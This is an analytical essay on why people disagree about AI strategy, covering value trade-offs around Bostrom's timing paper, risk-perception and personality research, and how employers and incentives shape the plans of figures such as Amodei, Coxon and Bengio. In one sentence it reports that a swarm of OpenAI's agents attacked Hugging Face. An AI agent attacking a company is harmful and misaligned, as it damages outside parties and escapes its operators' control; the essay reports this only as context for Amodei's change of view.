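Bostrom answered many of his critics in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the model measures the length and quality of people's lives but ignores what they want, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that he sees the person-affecting perspective as a possible part of a more plausible view, like one caucus in a parliament of moral theories, and would not defend it as correct overall. He added that concern for family could support either side, since people also care about their parents.

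Oliver Habryka argued that the premise determines the answer. If only the welfare of existing people matters, and only AI can make them immortal, humanity should gamble almost everything on AI. By the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on much slimmer chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments also spend far more on living citizens than on future ones. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

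Habryka's last point is damaging because even modest concern for the future changes the result. Another commenter reran the model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the launch moves from eight months to 11 years away, and the risk at launch falls to about 6%.

Some critics disputed the facts instead. They thought better medicine or less general AI might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom accepted that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer.

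Kulveit also expected people to quote the paper loosely in favour of acceleration. In February, Clark (2026) summarised it in *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Bostrom himself writes that his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

### How much risk, and who may accept it?

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Nearly everyone would refuse. He argues that AI companies, unlike the driver, have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

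Consent is hard to define on this scale. Häggström concedes that giving each person a veto would amount to a ban on any project that affects many people. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In his later criticism of Bostrom, he asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. Valuing consent favours a halt until the public has agreed, and the 2025 call for a prohibition relies on this value in making strong public support a condition for going ahead. Bostrom answered a similar complaint from Kulveit by saying that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from someone else's analysis of the options.

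People who agree that consent matters may still differ about how much risk to accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development. His own is 2%, partly because he hopes AI will protect humanity from other dangers. A 1% risk would be acceptable under this limit but not under Compton's limit of three in a million.

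It also matters what the limit applies to. Häggström warns against applying Aaronson's 2% separately to each new model, because after 35 releases extinction would be more likely than not. Risk also accumulates under a monthly limit. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* recounts the AI Futures Project's suggestion to cap the existential risk from each leading company, for example at 1% a month. A company at this limit would reach Aaronson's 2% in about two months and 11% in a year. Five such companies would together create a 45% risk in a year.

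### Liberty and the concentration of power

Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could require a strong system of control and push the world towards totalitarianism. Someone who values liberty above security can therefore accept an alarming forecast and still prefer ordinary regulation to a global halt. The Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains technologists interested in philosophy, counts autonomy and decentralisation among its basic commitments. Scher and colleagues, whose proposed halt depends on inspections and enforcement, give more weight to security.

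People who fear concentrated power may support a race or a halt, depending on whose power they fear. Suppose two officials agree that racing would reduce the chance of permanent rule by a foreign dictatorship from 30% to 10%, but raise the chance of extinction from 5% to 10%. If one thinks such rule would be half as bad as extinction, that official should favour racing, because avoiding 20 points of dictatorship risk is worth accepting up to 10 points of extinction risk, and racing adds only 5. The other, who thinks it would be a tenth as bad, should accept only 2 points and so oppose racing. Amodei's proposal that democracies withhold chips from their adversaries depends on a judgement of this kind.

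A reader of Bostrom's paper feared powerful people everywhere. He argued that if they aligned AI to themselves, everyone else might live in permanent servitude, which he considered worse than death. For someone who shares this fear, their own country winning the AI race could be as bad as losing it.

### Which of Chalmers's five disagreements are about values?

In his May 2026 Cosmos Institute essay, *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument*, Alex Chalmers (not David Chalmers, who wrote about verbal disputes) describes five disputes that he thinks lie beneath most arguments about AI. He starts from the observation that evidence cannot settle arguments about futures nobody has seen, so people rely on philosophy, political intuition or tribal loyalty instead.

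| Question | Opposing views | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Can language models be conscious? | Eleos AI: possibly, since many theories define consciousness by what a system does. Anil Seth: no, because consciousness depends on how living things sustain themselves | The nature of mind |
| Should governments act before harms appear? | Yoshua Bengio: prepare to license and pause development. Dean Ball and Tyler Cowen: respond to specific harms | Values and decision rules, with some facts about institutions |
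| Does greater capability bring better values? | Eliezer Yudkowsky: no, the two are independent. Harry Law: partly, because models absorb human values from text | How AI works |
| Can language models produce new explanations? | Dario Amodei: yes, discovery is a form of thinking. David Deutsch: no, they only recombine what people have written | The nature of knowledge |
| Will AI replace workers? | Noah Smith: people will keep the work they are relatively good at. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh: perhaps, but wages may be too low to live on | Economics |

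Only the question of whether to act before harms appear is mainly about values. Even there, opponents disagree about facts, such as whether governments can undo a bad rule and whether courts can respond quickly enough.

Some of the other questions also involve a value judgement. Tamay Besiroglu founded the company Mechanize to automate all human labour, and its founders expect the resulting wealth to keep people out of poverty. Someone who thinks work is valuable in itself could accept that forecast and still oppose the goal.

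Consciousness is similar, because learning that an AI system could suffer would not settle how much its suffering should count against a person's. If digital minds matter and would mostly live well, a long halt would prevent many good lives. David Wood recalls hearing at an AI summit that it might be unethical to prevent sentient AIs from existing, an argument he considers a sleight of hand. If digital minds would often suffer, the same concern for them favours delay. Chalmers notes that ChatGPT alone answers more than 2.5 billion queries a day, so a mistake could affect an enormous number of minds. Bostrom leaves digital minds out of his model as one of several "arcane" considerations.

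### The case that values are secondary

Almost everyone opposes human extinction, and the podcast study found that people who argue about AI risk mostly argue about causes and forecasts. Chalmers's list is consistent with this finding, since most of his questions are about minds, machines, knowledge or the economy.

Values also matter little when the forecast is extreme. In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. One policy reduces this to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. The paper does not convert risk into money, but few people who believed these figures would reject the policy. A critic would more likely dispute the 75%.

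Even people with unusual values need forecasts before they can choose a plan. Longtermists consider improving the distant future a key moral priority, and many regard AI as the greatest threat to that future this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the arguments for this threat are weak, problems such as poverty and climate change become relatively more important. Häggström, who has some sympathy for longtermism, now considers it "an impractical detour" in arguments about AI. He asks why anyone should debate the lives of people a million years from now when AI may kill everyone by 2030.

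### The case that values matter

Bostrom's paper answers Häggström's question. If only people alive today count, a substantial risk of extinction by 2030 might be worth taking, because most of them will otherwise die within a few decades. Häggström writes that Bostrom still believes premature superintelligence could well cause extinction, yet he finds Bostrom's support for moving quickly abhorrent. They disagree about future generations, consent, and the value of a much longer life, but do not seem to disagree about the danger.

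People who agree that extinction would be terrible can still disagree about how much to give up to make it less likely. Suppose that delay halves the risk, and that people range from treating extinction as 20 times as bad as the delay to treating it as 200 times as bad. Those at the low end will support delay only if the risk is above 10%, while those at the high end will support it at anything above 1%. They will all proceed at a risk of 0.1% and all delay at 75%, but they will disagree at 5%, which was the median answer from AI researchers in the 2023 survey.

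Values are unlikely to explain why someone who puts the risk at 0.1% disagrees with someone who puts it at 75%. They are much more likely to explain disagreements between people whose estimates lie between 1% and 10%.

### Asking about trade-offs directly

A crux map could include values if its authors asked people to choose between outcomes with the forecasts already filled in. For example:

*Superintelligence launched in 2030 would have a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of curing most diseases. An international halt would postpone the launch until 2050 and give researchers time to reduce the risk. How low would the risk in 2050 have to be for you to prefer the halt?*

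Someone who answers 9% would accept a 20-year delay to remove one percentage point of risk. Someone who answers 1% would accept the delay only if it removed nine points. If both expect research to reduce the risk to 4%, the first will support the halt and the second will oppose it, and their different answers are enough to explain why. In the earlier notation, L is 100 times D for the first person and about 11 times D for the second.

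Follow-up questions could show the reasons for the answer. Habryka suggests asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Nobody alive would die sooner, so anyone who finds this catastrophic probably cares about future generations. Other versions could keep the risks the same but require permanent surveillance of all large computers, or let one government control the result. Another could ask whether the person would accept the outcome if most of the world had voted against it.

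Asking people what they value is better than guessing. Bostrom cites a 1998 study that asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year of life they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who made decisions for them consistently underestimated this reluctance. A crux mapper who guesses an author's values from a published plan could make a similar mistake.

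The wording of such questions also matters. A commenter on Bostrom's paper quoted a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction "uniquely bad" when researchers asked about it in the simplest way. Some people may refuse to answer. Häggström expects that if you asked the average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would dismiss the question as absurd.

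## Do temperament and cultural outlook predict which strategy people prefer?

People's answers to questions about risk and liberty may depend on their general temperament or outlook, such as nervousness or a dislike of government interference. Researchers have studied this for decades, mostly with nuclear power and climate change, and have recently applied the same measures to AI. If people with the same beliefs about AI still choose different policies because of their temperament or outlook, a crux map of beliefs will miss part of the disagreement.

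### Three theories of risk perception

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed the cultural theory of risk in 1982. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) summarises the theory as saying that people's views of different hazards are correlated because they reflect cultural worldviews. The theory sorts worldviews by "grid", how far rank and rules limit what a person may do, and "group", how strongly people feel bound to a collective. It predicts that someone who dislikes both rank and collective control will tend to play down any danger that would justify restricting business, whether from a nuclear reactor or a chemical plant.

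The legal scholar Dan Kahan turned the two dimensions into survey scales and called his version cultural cognition. One scale runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism, and the other from individualism to communitarianism. Respondents rate their agreement with statements such as "Government should put limits on the choices individuals can make". In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked 1,540 Americans to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. Hierarchical individualists rated it 3.15 on average and egalitarian communitarians 7.4, a wider gap than political leanings alone would predict.

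Paul Slovic, one of Kahan's co-authors, is best known for different work, on why some hazards frighten people more than others. He and his colleagues found that dread and unfamiliarity explain much of the difference. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) retested this and found that dread covered catastrophic impact, fatal consequences and the feeling of dread itself, while unfamiliarity covered whether the public and scientists understand the hazard. For half the hazards, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third dimension.

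A takeover by superintelligence would score high on all three, which may help explain why the idea frightens people. High scores don't explain why people disagree, unless they see the hazard differently. Some do. About a third of the AI experts in Field's survey thought people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. For AI, "lack of control" is partly a factual question that opponents answer differently.

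### Does more knowledge widen the gap?

Kahan and colleagues also tested their participants' scientific knowledge and numeracy (the ability to use quantitative information). The best-informed participants disagreed most about climate change, though they should have disagreed least if ignorance caused the disagreement. As knowledge and numeracy increased, concern rose slightly among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell slightly among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap over nuclear power also widened as scores rose.

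Kahan and colleagues suggest that this is rational for each person. An oil worker's opinion about the climate has almost no effect on the climate, but he may lose his friends over it. People who reason well are also better at finding arguments for the view their friends hold. If this is right, it is a problem for the AI debate, because its participants are unusually good at reasoning.

A later experiment by Kahan and others seemed to confirm the explanation. Participants saw made-up results on gun control in a form that is easy to misread. Suppose crime fell in 200 cities with a gun ban and rose in 70, while it fell in 100 cities without a ban and rose in 20. The ban seems to work because 200 is the largest number, but crime fell in 74% of the cities with a ban and 83% of those without one. Numerate participants were better at reading such results correctly, except when the right answer was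 unwelcome to their political side.

That exception has not replicated well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five political topics. Numerate people did better by almost the same margin whether or not they would like the answer. Earlier attempts by other teams produced one success, six failures and three mixed results. A climate study, *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, was inconclusive on the same point.

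The survey pattern may still be real, and *Reasoning about climate change* treats it as established that partisan gaps in climate beliefs are larger among more numerate Americans. But it is now doubtful that these people use their ability to protect their side. Politics did affect the answers in Stagnaro and colleagues' experiment. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the right answer suited their side, even if they were good with numbers. This modest bias leaves plenty of room for evidence to change minds.

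### What predicts the public's support for slowing AI?

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analyses a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. Participants rated their support for slowing AI down and for banning some kinds of AI, including AI smarter than humans. The analysis added possible explanations for their support in three steps.

| Explanations included | Variation in support explained |
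|---|---|
| Age, gender, income, education, ethnicity, politics and exposure to AI | 6–8% |
| The above, plus trust in governments, AI companies and AI | 20–28% |
| All of the above, plus perceived risk | 46% |

With everything else held constant, a one standard deviation increase in perceived risk was associated with a 0.49 standard deviation increase in support for a slowdown and a 0.59 standard deviation increase in support for bans. Conservatives supported bans slightly more than liberals did, but political orientation made no difference to support for a slowdown.

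The analysis entered politics and demographics first, so the 6–8% includes any effect they have through people's trust or fears. This is evidence against the idea that people's views on AI policy simply follow their politics. But political orientation is a crude measure of outlook, and the survey had no personality or worldview scale. The perceived-risk score also mixes a forecast, that AI is likely to cause human extinction, with broader worries about harm. A generally fearful person would score high on it without having any particular theory about AI. Some people also tend to agree with any survey statement, which would exaggerate the link between perceived risk and support for bans, because agreeing raises the score on every statement about either.

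For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults in 2021. They measured individualism and egalitarianism with Kahan's scales, and used other scales for general risk aversion and scepticism about technology. The table shows how much of the variation their model explained with and without these four outlooks.

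| Attitude | With outlooks | Without outlooks |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit society | 26% | 11% |
| AI should be used | 47% | 46% |
| AI should be carefully managed | 24% | 9% |
| Government should regulate AI | 20% | 8% |

Outlook predicts support for regulation moderately well. It seems to make no difference to support for using AI, but only because the statistical model also includes people's views of AI's benefits, which outlook helps to predict. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) similarly reports that people judge AI more by how useful it seems than by fears of harm. Support for slowing AI down appears to depend more on those fears.

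Some of these links are close to circular. The scale for scepticism about technology includes the statement "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", which is a belief about the world that someone could hold because of AI. Similarly, a person who rejects government limits on individual choices in general has already given much of their view on regulation.

The direction of the effects also differed from earlier research on other technologies. Egalitarian and risk-averse people were more supportive of AI than others were, and egalitarians were also more in favour of AI weapons. *Attitudes towards AI* cites other research that linked egalitarian values to negative views, so the direction isn't settled. People who oppose nuclear power may therefore not be the same people who want to halt AI.

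Conservatives in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' survey were less keen on both AI and government regulation of it. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, people on the right were also more likely to want governments to pass no regulation of AI systems that might have experiences. Along with conservatives' slightly greater support for bans in 2023, these findings suggest that distrust of AI can increase a person's support for restrictions while distrust of government reduces it. Which effect is stronger may depend on the policy. An outlook that predicts support for a domestic testing law may not predict support for a treaty. For treaties, a more relevant question in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* is whether people would give up some national sovereignty to solve global problems.

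*End of world beliefs are common* reports that a third of Americans expect the world to end in their lifetime. In a study of 1,409 people, such beliefs predicted how willing they were to support extreme action against global risks, including technological ones. One of the researchers, Billet, told the German broadcaster DW that people who think the end is in God's hands are less willing to take action that requires sacrifice. Two people who both expect catastrophe can therefore disagree about prevention because they disagree about the cause. Their beliefs about the cause are part of their religious outlook, but they are also factual beliefs and a crux of the disagreement.

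### Personality tests

Studies that use personality tests mostly ask people how they feel about AI, not what governments should do. In June 2023, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano gave 402 Americans a ten-question personality test and asked them about fears such as AI taking over the world. According to their abstract, *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, agreeable people were more positive about AI, and neurotic or lonely people were less positive. *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) adds that sociable people and those with higher self-esteem were also more positive. *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) links positive experiences of AI to a sense of personal control.

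These patterns don't hold everywhere. In *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality traits*, a study of 253 students in China, the more neurotic students had fewer negative attitudes to AI (a correlation of −0.26), the opposite of what the American results would suggest. Students who were more open to experience had more positive attitudes (0.37) and also more negative ones (0.25), perhaps because they think about AI more and have more opinions of both kinds. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* found that extraverted women were less likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity, but found no such link for men.

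The strongest of these correlations, 0.37, accounts for only about 14% of the variation in attitudes. The correlations also leave out beliefs about the technology, such as whether AI will develop goals of its own. If an anxious person is negative about AI, they don't show whether the reason is a gloomy temperament or what that person expects AI to do.

### Thinner evidence about experts

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also surveyed 425 master's students who had just finished a graduate AI course. Most worked in technical jobs, though only 12% worked directly on AI. Compared with the public, they were less individualistic, less averse to risk, less sceptical of technology and more egalitarian. Yet the two groups supported government regulation almost equally, with averages 0.02 points apart on a five-point scale. Groups with very different outlooks can therefore hold nearly the same average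 policy view, although other differences between these two groups may have offset the effect of outlook. Among the students, outlook was related to support for using AI in much the same way as among the public, but the sample was too small to fit the full model.

For people who work on AI risk, the evidence is little more than impressions from the 2023 forecasting collaboration, whose participants were not given personality tests. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and answered email more readily, and suggested that they might be more conscientious. Some early reviewers of the institute's report guessed that the concerned participants might be more open to experience.

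Both suggestions have simpler explanations. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, who earn that title by answering many questions carefully over long periods, so their diligence may reflect how the institute recruited them rather than their views on AI. The guess about openness came from readers, who already knew which side held the more unusual opinion and may have based their guess on that. A test would probably not have answered the question, because with only 22 people, a correlation must be about 0.57 or stronger for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The correlations in the studies of the public were all well below that.

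### Long arguments and base rates

How the two groups reason may matter more than their personalities. The concerned participants were more willing to trust long theoretical arguments, while the sceptics relied more on base rates (how often similar things have happened before).

This difference can change a forecast a lot. Suppose an argument for catastrophe has six independent steps that must all be right. Someone who thinks each step is 90% likely to be right will give the whole argument a 53% chance, while someone who thinks each is 70% likely will give it 12%. The second person may expect a mistake somewhere without being able to find one. The first can reply that catastrophe doesn't depend on a single argument, and that three separate arguments with a 12% chance each would together give about 31%.

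Trust in long arguments about AI could be a temperament, a learned method, or a belief about which arguments work. If it is a temperament, the same people should also trust long arguments about inflation or epidemics, and training should change them little. If it is a learned method, a forecasting course should move people towards base rates. If it is a belief, evidence about how past arguments turned out should change it. Researchers could collect long arguments about past technologies, hide the outcomes, and ask both people who trust such arguments and people who prefer base rates to estimate how many came true. Someone who expected 60% and learned that the figure was 15% would have a reason to trust such arguments less.

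The institute lists the link between trust in theory and accuracy as a question for future research. Its 2022 tournament comes closest to an answer so far, but the results for AI and climate technology point in opposite directions. People could also still disagree after looking at past arguments, because they must decide which ones resemble the argument about superintelligence.

### When temperament is an excuse

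Explaining an opinion by temperament can be a way to avoid answering it. A nervous engineer who says a bridge is cracked may be right, as may a calm one who says it is safe, and the way to find out is to inspect the bridge. In the AI debate, each side can call the other anxious or complacent, but neither description bears on whether AI can be controlled.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed that outlook shapes attitudes to AI and not the reverse, because AI was too minor a public issue in 2021 to change anyone's basic values. They acknowledge that models with different causal assumptions could fit the data equally well. Their assumption is weaker now that AI is a major political issue. A year of reading about human extinction may make someone score as more anxious on a personality test.

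A trait may also affect which strategy a person prefers by changing their beliefs. A curious person might read more about AI risk, find the arguments convincing and therefore support a halt. Curiosity would then predict support for a halt, but the belief about risk would still be the crux, and good evidence against that belief should change the person's mind.

### Separating traits from beliefs

Mediation analysis estimates how much of a trait's effect passes through a belief. In its simplest form, it uses two equations:

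belief = a × trait + controls

support = b × belief + c × trait + controls

The indirect effect, which passes through the belief, is a × b. The direct effect is c, the difference the trait makes among people who hold the same belief. Suppose, in standard deviations, a is 0.3, b is 0.5 and c is 0.05. The indirect effect is then 0.15 and the total is 0.20, so three-quarters of the trait's influence passes through the belief. If a were 0.1 and c were 0.15, the total would be the same, but three-quarters of it would be direct, and changing the belief would do much less to reduce the difference in which strategy people prefer.

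O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did a similar analysis, with the perceived benefits of AI as the belief. About half of the effect of outlook and demographics on support for using AI passed through perceived benefits, and the rest was direct. For regulation, much less passed through perceived benefits. But outlook may still affect views on regulation through beliefs the model didn't measure, such as whether governments are competent to regulate AI. The effect of any belief the analyst leaves out is included in c, so it can be mistaken for an effect of temperament.

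A better study would therefore measure every belief on the crux map, including how dangerous AI is, whether a treaty would hold and how much delay would help. It would also include the trade-off questions about values, because a cautious person may accept the same forecasts as others but tolerate less risk. Participants would take the personality test first. Researchers would record what participants read about AI over the following year, then ask about their beliefs and finally about policies. Randomly giving some participants evidence about one belief, as in the treaty experiment described earlier, would provide a sounder estimate of b. Nobody can assign temperaments at random, so a and c would remain less certain. Detecting a direct effect as small as 0.05 would take roughly 3,100 people, which is feasible in a survey of the public but hard in a survey of specialists in AI risk.

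## How far do institutional position and incentives explain what a plan says?

Authors also have employers, funders and audiences. An international halt would end much of Anthropic's business, for example, and its chief executive, unsurprisingly, opposes one. At least four processes could produce such a match between an institution's interests and its plan.

| Route | What happens | What a researcher would see |
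|---|---|---|
| Selection | People join organisations that fit their views | Recruits already differ from people who went elsewhere |
| Influence | Organisations change their members' views | Views move after people join |
| Silence | Members keep quiet about disagreement | Private answers differ from public ones |
| Feasibility | Authors recommend only what their organisation or audience can do | Authors would prefer another plan if they had more power |

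Selection, where people join institutions whose views they already share, is compatible with crux mapping because the beliefs they held before joining can still explain the plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits came because of a responsible practice the company was known for. He has an interest in saying so, but at least some people very likely do choose an AI company for its reputation.

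Influence is a bigger problem for a crux map, because the stated beliefs may be rationalisations. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that he played down his colleagues' warnings for years and believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He was a university professor, so people can reason this way without owning shares in a company.

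When people don't say what they believe, a mapper records the wrong beliefs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI before he led the AI Futures Project, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI.

The options an author considers depend partly on what is feasible for them. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes three steps. The first is to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic could do alone and promptly did. The other two are coordination among companies in democracies, some of which he thinks needs government support, and coordination with authoritarian governments. A campaigner who doesn't run a company has less reason to start with a step that one company can take alone.

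### Four plans and their authors' institutions

| Authors | Part for their own kind of institution | What incentives would predict | What they would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, at a frontier laboratory | Build AI carefully and draw rivals towards better practices | Rejecting a pause; keeping chips from China | Legal speed limits that would also bind Anthropic |
| Scher and colleagues, at MIRI, which campaigns for a halt | Small; governments and inspectors do most of the work | Measures whose costs fall mainly on others | A plan that doesn't centre on MIRI's own research |
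| Predd and colleagues, at RAND, which advises the US government on security | Turn polarised debates into concrete strategies | A central place for security and policy analysis | An emphasis on interests shared with China |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, academics | Test AI independently and advise institutions | Transparency and outside evaluation | Wide diffusion, which profits companies they often criticise |

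The last two columns are less informative than they look, because it is easy to find a motive for any feature of a plan after reading it. Amodei supports speed limits, so a critic can say that he is protecting Anthropic's lead. If he had opposed them, the critic could have said that he was protecting its revenue. Incentives explain his position only if the critic commits beforehand to a prediction of what it will be.

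Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and that he would revise any that hindered the company. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but Karpf replies that supervision works in banking because governments require it. Karpf also expects that evaluators earning a fifth as much as the staff around them would end up applying for jobs at the company. Amodei's plan partly answers the first point, since he wants governments to make evaluators compulsory, but that would not close the pay gap.

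Amodei's views changed in 2026 while his employer stayed the same, so his case partly tests how far institutional position explains what a plan says. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned against "doomerism" and complained that some people had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. By September he wanted companies to slow down, and by November he wanted legislation. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

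A fixed incentive can't explain a change, but Anthropic's incentives may have changed too. By September, Karpf described Anthropic as winning the race, and a leader usually has less to lose from a speed limit than a company trying to catch up. A better test would be whether Amodei still wants the limit if Anthropic falls behind. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. This is a crux, but he puts it in a parenthesis and gives no threshold.

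### Why did Coxon leave and Hubinger stay?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed at the company but publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

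The two men's forecasts seem too similar to explain their different choices. What matters for someone deciding whether to stay is the difference their own presence makes. Suppose a researcher's safety work inside a company lowers the risk of catastrophe by i, her contribution to the company's speed raises it by a, and she could lower it by o from outside. If she cares only about this risk, she should stay when

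i − a > o.

The total risk doesn't appear in the inequality, so two people who both put it at 10% can make opposite choices.

Coxon and Hubinger might even agree about everything in it. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its general abilities, so his a was probably large and his i small. Hubinger's job is to make models safer. Both could think alignment researchers should stay and pretraining researchers should leave.

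Values may also matter. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Someone who believes that could refuse to take part even if leaving did not reduce the risk.

Joe Benton is a closer comparison with Hubinger because he worked on Anthropic's safety team. He left in late August to join the evaluators at METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton shares Coxon's view of the danger and argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. If he and Hubinger disagree, it seems to be about where a safety researcher has more influence.

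Money doesn't explain Coxon's exit well. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his first shares would have vested, though he still has equity in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared it would have to, and he thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people there justify pressing on. So his case against Anthropic is partly a prediction about what it will do, based on four months there.

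Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately replied to Huamani (2026), whose article *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* noted that Anthropic had recently promised to put safety before speed when the two conflict. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Anthropic later told CBS its safeguards were among the industry's strongest, while OpenAI declined to comment. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. They still differ on the remedy, since Coxon had written that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, and Amodei's plan lets training continue.

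### Robinson's complaint and Bengio's advice

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his objection that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error and then improves its guardrails. He argues that this approach guarantees occasional failures, and that these failures are growing as systems become more capable. His published case doesn't depend on a probability of extinction. He wants the rigour of a nuclear power plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

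Both statements could be true, since practices can improve every year and still fall short of what a nuclear regulator would accept. The dispute is about a decision rule (how many failures are tolerable while a company learns) and a fact (whether the next failure will be small enough to learn from). Robinson had tried to influence the company from inside for longer than Coxon had, so his exit is better evidence that he found such influence hard, though it is still one person's account.

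According to Fortune (2026), Coxon said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but felt locked in a race. If he is right, evidence of danger might change minds at OpenAI, but Anthropic's staff would need evidence that their rivals would also slow down.

Bengio addressed his October letter to people who already put safety first, so he could largely take their forecasts and values for granted and argue about where they should work. Two weeks earlier, he had told the UN Security Council that the companies admit the risks, offer no convincing technical solution and keep racing anyway.

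Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build trustworthy AI and has CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). This gives him a stake of his own, since people who follow his advice might come to work there. But he dates his change of mind to the release of ChatGPT in 2022, about three years before he founded LawZero, so LawZero can't have caused it.

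Bengio's advice could also backfire by changing who stays at a company. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees are seriously worried about extinction and half of them leave. The share who are worried falls from 30% to about 18%, although nobody has changed their mind, and the company's next plan may be less cautious. Bengio would have to show that the departures slow the company down, or strengthen outside pressure on it, enough to make up for this.

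### Research on the culture of AI safety

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues have studied AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared ideas about what counts as knowledge and how to produce it. They trace how the field grew out of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and concern about existential risk. They also describe how its members develop and spread ideas through online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

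These mechanisms both select people and influence them. Career advice, a form of community-building, steers people who are already worried into certain jobs, and the web forums may then change what they think. Prizes let a funder decide which questions are worth a researcher's time. Funders can also affect whose views are counted. The grantmaker behind the 2023 forecasting project, for example, suggested participants for the project's concerned side.

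Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe the AI safety community in depth and not to cover parallel communities, such as researchers who work on AI's present-day harms. Their study therefore can't show that AI safety is more closed than those communities, or that its members would hold different beliefs if they had trained elsewhere.

The podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* makes the stronger claim that the AI safety community keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency, much of it rooted in American hostility to China. This fits some plans better than others. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but Scher and colleagues want China to help lead a halt, and Plan A depends on Chinese inspectors verifying what American companies do.

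Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* is more sympathetic. It argues that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, ask who belongs to the field, a question that comes before either criticism. On the simplest definition, the field includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but they find that people in the field often talk about it in ways that conflict with this. If a study counts only people who worry about extinction as members, its finding that members worry about extinction follows from how it defined membership.

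### When is an interest evidence?

An author's interests or temperament can't make an argument invalid. If Amodei argues that a pause would fail because nobody could verify it, readers can check the steps themselves.

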